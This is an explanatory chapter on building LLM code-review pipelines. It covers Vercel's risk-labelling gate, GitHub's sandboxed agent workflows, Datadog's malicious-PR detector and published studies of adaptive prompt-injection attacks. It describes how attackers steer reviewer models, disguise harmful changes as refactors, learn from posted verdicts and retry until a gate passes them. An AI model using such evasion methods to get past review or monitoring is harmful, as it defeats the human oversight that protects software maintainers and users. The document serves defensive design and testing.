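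## How should a review pipeline be built for each role?

A clear report from the model helps a person decide whether to merge a change, but a team can also set up its pipeline to merge changes based on the model's verdict alone. Engineers disagree about whether that verdict should ever be enough, partly because they assume different attackers.

### Should a model hold a gate at all?

In *LLMs Are Not Security Mitigations*, Kellogg argues against building a review pipeline. His example is an application that writes database commands in response to users' requests, asks a model whether each command is safe, and then runs it. Anyone who sends a request influences what the checking model reads, so they can steer the check. They could also steer a second model that checked the first. For Kellogg, security means removing ways to attack, for example by giving the application a read-only database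 account, and a model's review removes none. The review also uses computing capacity and sometimes rejects harmless code. If the application keeps rewriting and resubmitting what the model rejects, a few false alarms can lead to an outage.

Kellogg concludes that such a check has no value against a competent attacker. That goes too far for code review, where Sonnet 5 stopped roughly four fifths of the code-changing attacks by Gong and colleagues. But he is right that a model only lowers the attacker's odds of success, whereas a read-only account stops a deletion every time. He also makes an exception for review during development, because a team usually has little to fear from its own employees. That exception doesn't cover a public repository that accepts changes from strangers.

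In the middle position, a model may advise but not decide. rustc-dev-guide's *Reviewing with LLMs*, written for people who work on the Rust compiler, recommends treating a model's review as advisory. It also warns against using the model that wrote a change as the only reviewer, because models are sometimes biased toward their own output. It recommends using a linter (a program that checks code against fixed rules) instead of a model where a linter can do the job. For instance, if a project has its own safe way of starting other programs, a model could configure the linter to forbid the unsafe way, instead of looking for it in every change. The guide's reasons are cost and convenience, but this is also good security advice, because a linter's result doesn't depend on how the author describes the change.

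The case for letting a model decide comes from the web hosting company Vercel. One of its largest repositories contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and gets over 400 pull requests a week. Each one used to need a person's approval, and the average wait before merging was 29 hours. Yet over half of the approvals had no comments, and 18% of pull requests were approved in under five minutes. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, conclude that mandatory review "was already theater". The argument is that if people approve most changes with little scrutiny, a model can approve the safest ones without making the code less safe, and people will have more time for the others. As with the surveys of silent approvals, "theater" is a bit strong, because a reviewer who wrote nothing may still have read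 the change, but a team that defends human review should be able to show that it catches problems.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Kellogg accepts model review where the team trusts the authors, and Vercel never lets its model approve a change from an author it doesn't trust. The remaining dispute is about untrustworthy changes from trusted accounts, where somebody has stolen the account or misled the coding agent that uses it.

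### How Vercel's gate works

Google's Gemini reads the diff, title and description of each pull request and labels it HIGH or LOW risk, for about five cents each. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers styling, documentation, tests, disabled features, and refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The system approves LOW pull requests itself, which satisfies the merge rule. It posts a warning on HIGH ones, and a person must approve them.

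The model has to quote lines from the diff, then explain its reasoning, and give the label last, so that it looks at the evidence before choosing one.

A person must review some changes whatever the model concludes. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always rated HIGH, and so is any change to a path protected by the CODEOWNERS file, which lists who must approve changes to particular parts of a repository. The model also labels pull requests from first-time contributors and placeholder accounts, but the system never approves them automatically.

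Vercel gave the model no tools, and the model can return only two valid labels, which lead to an approval or a warning comment. An attacker who completely controls the model therefore can't use it to run a command or fetch a key. Ordinary software strips invisible characters from the model's input and removes images and unencrypted links from its output before posting it.

If the model crashes or returns an invalid answer, the pull request goes to a person. Vercel calls this "fail-open", but the usual term is "fail-closed", because nothing merges without a review. The design is sensible, but a team that borrowed the name without reading the details could easily build a gate that merges unreviewed code when the model fails.

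Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model labelled pull requests without affecting anything, while the team spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt. In the second, the system posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could report mistakes. In the third, a LOW label began to count as an approval. Before starting, the team agreed to stop if the engineers turned against the system, if rollbacks of deployed code tripled, or if the share of merged changes that engineers later reverted rose above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%.

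Engineers merged 671 low-risk pull requests without review and reverted none of them. They reverted two of the 513 low-risk pull requests that people reviewed anyway. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours. The only rollback involving an incident was of a change that the model had labelled HIGH and a person had then approved.

### What 671 merges can show

These results are good evidence that the system didn't let through many more ordinary mistakes. They aren't conclusive even on that, because people chose which low-risk changes to review and may have picked the trickier ones. If the unreviewed changes had the same underlying revert rate as the reviewed ones, 0.39%, a run of 671 without a revert would still happen about 7% of the time.

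These figures are very weak evidence about attacks. Engineers revert a change when they notice something wrong with it, but a program with a well-hidden vulnerability still works normally. There may also have been no attacks among the 671, in which case the count would have been zero however easy the model was to fool. The limit of 5.1% has the same weakness, since a successful attack would not change it.

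Phamous and colleagues' headline figure, that 58% of all pull requests merge without a human reviewer, is hard to reconcile with their report that people chose to review 43% of the low-risk ones. That leaves 57% of low-risk pull requests unreviewed, so the overall share couldn't exceed 57% even if every pull request were low-risk. The two figures may come from different weeks, or the 58% may be a share of only the low-risk changes.

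A more serious problem is the default label. Vercel says it tuned the classifier to prefer a false HIGH to a false LOW, but also that the label defaults to LOW when the model can't find evidence of risk in the code. This default suits honest authors, because most of their harmless changes contain no such evidence, but an attacker who uses evasion tries to keep such evidence out of a harmful change. In the file library, a rewritten path check that only looks equivalent to the old one would pass for a refactor, which is on the LOW list. Defaulting to HIGH would require the model to find evidence that a change is harmless before labeling it LOW.

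The classifier labels 92% of security-related pull requests HIGH, so the other 8% could merge without review unless one of the fixed rules applies. Those rates are for honest changes, and an attacker would write theirs to resemble the 8%. Vercel's gate matches the case in the earlier arithmetic where approval by either the model or the human is enough. With the same invented values for the human reviewer, the gate beats human review alone only if the model misses fewer than 37.5% of harmful changes. Gong and colleagues' strongest attack on Sonnet 5 succeeded more often than that.

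Phamous and colleagues describe the worst case as "one low-risk PR getting auto-approved". But an attacker would try to get a *high-risk* change labelled LOW, and could do it more than once. The system posts its label and reasons on every pull request, including those from untrusted authors, so anyone who can open one can learn how the model reacts to different versions of a change.

The rule about untrusted authors therefore probably does more for security than anything in the prompt, because an attacker needs an account that Vercel already trusts, which is much harder to get than a LOW label.

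### Separating reading from writing

A reviewer shouldn't hold keys or carry out its own requests, whatever its role. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside a project's automation, is a detailed example of this design. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse its legitimate channels.

The agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall that allows connections only to approved sites. A separate program holds the key for the agent's language model and forwards the agent's calls to it. Another program holds the credentials for outside tools. The agent can read the repository, but to post a comment or open a pull request, it must add a request to a queue.

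After the agent has finished, ordinary software checks the queue. It rejects any kind of action that the team hasn't allowed and limits the number of actions, for example to three pull requests per run. It can also remove web addresses and anything that looks like a key. A separate job, which does have permission to write, then carries out whatever remains. The system logs network traffic, model calls and tool use throughout, so that people can reconstruct what happened if something goes wrong.

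GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the program holding the model's key isn't a barrier against code already running in the agent's container. That code couldn't take the key, but it could presumably still use the model through the program and run up the bill.

Before the writing job starts, a gate run by a model also checks the queued requests and code for leaked secrets and malicious changes. The gate has no permission to write, but it can stop the workflow. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the workflow also stops if this check fails to run. Requests that pass are still subject to all the other limits, so an attacker who fools this model gains much less than one who fools Vercel's. By default, though, the check uses the same model as the agent with a different prompt, so whatever fooled the agent may also fool the check. The Rust guide's advice against letting a model review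 its own work applies here too.

Another safeguard limits what the agent sees. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls the search for suspicious text "a cat-and-mouse game", because attackers learn to rephrase. GitHub instead filters text by author. In public repositories, the agent by default sees only content from owners, members and collaborators. This suits an agent that writes documentation but is awkward for a reviewer, whose job is to read what strangers submit. A trusted person can let a particular item through by labeling it. A maintainer could presumably admit a stranger's pull request this way while keeping other strangers' comments on it hidden.

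An agent's authority depends partly on which actions the team lets it request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists the actions a team can allow, including merging a pull request, which is still experimental. If the team has allowed merges, an agent with no permission to change anything can still cause one by requesting it, provided the change meets the team's other conditions.

### Design patterns and the one attack they leave

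Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can reliably resist injection with current models. They propose building narrower agents, constrained so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to do this, and the last column below shows how each applies to review.

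| Pattern | How it works | A use in review |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Choosing which of several standard checks to run |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads anything untrusted | Committing in advance to read the diff, run the tests and post one comment |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one item and return a restricted answer, which another step combines | Scoring each job application separately |
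| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Keeping the model that can run commands away from the description |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, which calls tools and tool-less models | Running the same review steps on every submission |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text once the model no longer needs it | Checking the code again without the author's description |

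If one model reads a set of job applications together, a hidden sentence in one can tell it to reject everyone who worked for a certain company. A map-reduce design isolates the applications by having a separate model read each one and return only a score, or fixed facts such as years of experience. Ordinary software then picks the highest scores, and the hidden sentence can't affect the other candidates' scores.

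A malicious application can still raise its own author's score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the applicant could do the same by sending an impressive application. For a gate, this is the main weakness, because an attacker who submits a harmful change wants a good verdict on that change and may not care about any other. A gate also can't fully satisfy the rule, because the reviewer has to read untrusted input to decide on approval, and approval is an action that can have side effects. The patterns can protect everything around the verdict, and they work better for a commenter, whose verdict triggers nothing by itself.

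### Why a fixed list of attacks isn't a test

Testing a defence against known attacks can give a misleading picture of whether it works, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They studied 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. In the originally published tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded.

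The researchers attacked each defence in a way suited to it. Their programs proposed an attack, scored the result, kept what worked and revised it, many times over. More than 500 people also competed to break defences by hand. Most of the 12 defences failed over 90% of the time:

| Kind of defence | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, adapted ones over 95% |
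| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% with fixed attacks, 96% with adapted ones |
| A separate detector | Four programs that screen text for attacks | Over 90% against three of them, 71% against the fourth |
| A secret check | MELON, which runs the model a second time on a different task and compares its actions | 76%, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

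On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers with few resources spent on defense.

These percentages don't predict how often attacks on a code reviewer would succeed, because the benchmarks covered other tasks, and the attackers had plenty of computing power and sometimes saw the detector's confidence score. In tests by Gong and colleagues, text attacks on newer code reviewers succeeded far less often. The same caution about testing still applies to code reviewers, because a defence that stops every attack on a list may fail against attacks that aren't on it.

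Vercel requires its classifier to pass three injection scenarios before every deployment. These tests are a good way to catch prompt changes that break something, but they don't measure resistance to an attacker who keeps trying. Phamous and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they cite these results. The scenarios also don't cover persuasive false claims or well-disguised flaws.

### Building a commenter

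A commenter can't merge anything, so the first priority is to stop it from leaking secrets. After an attack on the repositories of Datadog, a monitoring software company, its employees Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper published advice on running models in automated workflows in *When an AI agent came knocking*. In their sample workflow, a model sorts pull requests into three categories by title. The first step writes the title to a file. In the second, the model may read only that file and write only to one other. A third step checks that the answer is one of the three allowed words. Only the last step, which applies the label, receives a token that can make changes on GitHub.

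The sample still gives the model's API key to the step that runs the model. GitHub avoids this by keeping the key in a separate program. A commenter should have that protection too, because many of the leaks described earlier involved this key.

A review is harder to check than a category because it is free text. The step that posts it can limit its length, remove links and images, and reject any finding that cites a file or line that doesn't exist. It can also search for keys, though this won't catch a key that the model has altered. It should list any files that the pipeline shortened or skipped, give the version of the code that the model read, and post a notice if no review arrives.

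A team also needs to know whether the comments improve people's decisions. Vercel has some evidence from HIGH-risk pull requests, which still required human approval. After the system was introduced, the share of reviews raising a security concern on these pull requests rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The warnings may have made reviewers look harder, reviewers may have had more time, or some may have repeated the warnings. A comparison of two periods can't separate these explanations.

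A better test would plant known flaws in a copy of the project, with the maintainers' consent, and randomly decide which changes come with an automated review. The team could estimate how often people miss a flaw when there is no automated review, when the review doesn't mention the flaw, and when it flags it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 390 reviews in each group, while Tufano and colleagues had 24. Companies that sell automated reviewers could run such a trial far more easily than a single project could. A small team can at least ask maintainers to record a provisional decision before they open the automated review, and count how often they change it and in which direction.

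### Building a gate

The safest gate lets the model add human reviews but not waive any that the rules require. Even if an attacker fools the model completely, the change still faces every check it would have faced without the model, though people may review it less carefully because the model found nothing.

This gives up the time Vercel saved, because all of the saving comes from waiving reviews. A team that wants some of that time back can use fixed rules to decide which reviews to waive. The rules might, for example, exempt stylesheet-only changes from established contributors, and the model would then read those changes and send any suspicious ones to a person. Vercel's model rarely labels styling or documentation changes HIGH (0.2% and 0.4% of the time), so rules like these might cover many of the same pull requests.

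The team has to choose the exempt files carefully. Even an exemption for documentation can cover instruction files such as AGENTS.md and REVIEW.md. In the attack on Datadog, the dangerous part of the pull request was the *name* of a file in a documentation folder, because one of the project's workflows inserted the names of changed files into a command. The Rust guide bans code written by models from parts of the compiler "where wrong code does not look wrong". The same test can identify the parts of a project where a gate should always require a knowledgeable person.

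Rules based on a pull request's author need similar care. A stranger can write an issue that prompts the project's own coding agent to open a pull request. The gate should treat that change as the stranger's, even though its listed author looks trusted.

The gate should also check the author's claims without relying on the author. For the file library, the pipeline can request a file outside the public folder, using a test from the base branch, which the author couldn't edit. It can also ask a second model, which hasn't seen the description, to find the code that blocks such a request. If the author claims that the team approved the change earlier, software can look for an approval from a maintainer's account. If the safety of the change depends on a claim that the pipeline can't settle, a person should check that claim.

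Maintainers can also turn each flaw a person finds into a fixed rule. After they learn that someone tried to remove the path check, they can add a permanent test that fails whenever a request gets out of the folder. This test will catch every future deletion of the check, though it may miss the version of the attack that uses links leading out of the folder. Gong and colleagues' stricter prompts and scanning tool are also worth adding, given the modest overhead they measured.

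Limiting retries helps because an attacker's small chance of success on each attempt adds up over many attempts. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Opus 4.6. The figure was 40.7% for Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% for Haiku 4.5 after only ten attempts. These are older models, and the attempts weren't code reviews. If the attempts were independent, the Opus figure would mean about a 0.24% chance per attempt, or 1.2% over five. A person should therefore take over after two or so rejections. The pipeline also needs to recognise the same change when it comes back from a different account, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the limit by switching accounts.

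Before the gate goes live, testers should try hard to get past it. They should know how it works, see the same feedback a contributor would, and adapt after each failure. The team should count an attack as successful only if an exploit works on the approved code, because a model judging the results can be fooled too. The test also needs genuine submissions, including some that look suspicious.

Vercel's three phases are a good way to introduce a gate, but the silent phase should include planted attacks, since there may be no real ones. The team should stop the rollout if the model misses too many. A small volunteer project probably doesn't have the resources for all this, and would do better with a model that only comments and has no access to secrets, leaving the decision to a maintainer.

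### Alerts for investigators

A reviewer can also report to people other than the author or maintainer. Datadog has built a detector called BewAIre that reads the company's pull requests, nearly 10,000 a week, and alerts its security engineers to any it classifies as malicious. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues explain in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that BewAIre looks for signs of bad intent, such as code that sends passwords to an unknown site, whereas most scanners look for known kinds of faulty code.

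This is close to the passive monitoring that Kellogg recommends as an alternative to blocking. In the commercial version, the findings go to investigators instead of appearing in the pull request's comments, according to Qian, Blazquez and Hamsen in *Detect source code attacks with Datadog Code Threat Detection*. The investigators can open a case, dismiss the alert or declare an incident. Datadog's reason is that these findings point to active attacks. An attacker who never sees the verdict also can't use it to improve the next attempt.

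On a test set of several hundred pull requests, the detector had an accuracy of over 99.3% and a balanced accuracy of over 93.5%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of malicious changes that the detector catches and the share of harmless ones that it passes. If the detector passes nearly all the harmless changes, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% means that it misses about 13% of the malicious ones. The set seems to have contained at most a few dozen malicious changes, so the true miss rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The detector caught every malicious commit linked to a collection of known attacks on software packages.

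Datadog also reports a false alarm rate of 0.03%. A test set of hundreds is too small to produce that figure, because one false alarm among a thousand harmless changes would be a rate of 0.1%. The figure may come from everyday use, where it would mean about three false alarms a week. An early version raised false alarms on over 10% of changes, which would be around 1,000 a week, and no team would keep investigating that many. Lamb and colleagues spent six months reducing the rate, partly by telling the model to ignore patterns that had proved harmless. They also ran the detector for several months while the security team judged every alert, and had the company's attack specialists try to deceive it.

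To handle very large changes, the detector splits the diff into pieces, judges each one and keeps the most severe verdict. A malicious verdict on one piece therefore stands however many others are harmless, which makes it harder to hide an attack in thousands of ordinary lines. An attack could still get through if each piece looks harmless on its own. The detector also stops splitting after a set number of pieces, so it may not examine all of an enormous change properly.

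The detector also reads changes from trusted accounts, which helps because rules based on authorship can't stop an attacker who is using a stolen account. In the 2025 attack on tj-actions, a widely used tool for GitHub workflows, the attacker had a stolen access token and made the malicious commit look like the work of a well-known bot. When Datadog ran its detector on that commit, the detector flagged it.

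However, an alert doesn't stop an attack, as Datadog found on February 27, 2026. An account that claimed to be an autonomous AI agent opened a pull request on one of the company's public projects. Seventeen seconds later, the project's workflow ran the attacker's command, which failed. The detector's alert arrived 16 seconds after that. Eighteen minutes after the first pull request, the attacker opened a second one, and this time the command worked. The attacker then added a harmless commit on a new branch.

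The detector flagged both attacks, but fixed rules kept the damage small. Nobody could change the project's main branch without a pull request, workflows couldn't approve pull requests, and the vulnerable workflow had no important secrets. Hamsen and colleagues merged a fix the same day. Automatically disabling the workflow after the first alert might have prevented the second attack. That would make the detector a gate that can only block, and at three false alarms a week, the interruptions might be acceptable.

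The table sets out the design for each role, with separate rows for gates that can waive human review and gates that can't.

| Role | Worst outcome | Essential control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter | It leaks a key, or a clean review leads a maintainer to merge a harmful change | No secrets within the model's reach, and a separate step that checks and posts the comments | People's decisions on planted flaws, with and without the reviewer |
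| Gate that can only escalate | It blocks an urgent repair | A second maintainer who can release the change after reading the objection | Genuine submissions, including honest changes that look suspicious |
| Gate that can waive human review | A harmful change merges and no person has looked at it | Fixed rules that decide which changes are eligible before the model reads them | Attackers who adapt to the gate, scored by whether an exploit works on the approved code |
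| Detector that alerts investigators | The attack finishes before anyone responds, or investigators stop reading the alerts | Tight limits on what workflows can do, whether or not an alert arrives | Unannounced practice attacks, timed from submission to response |
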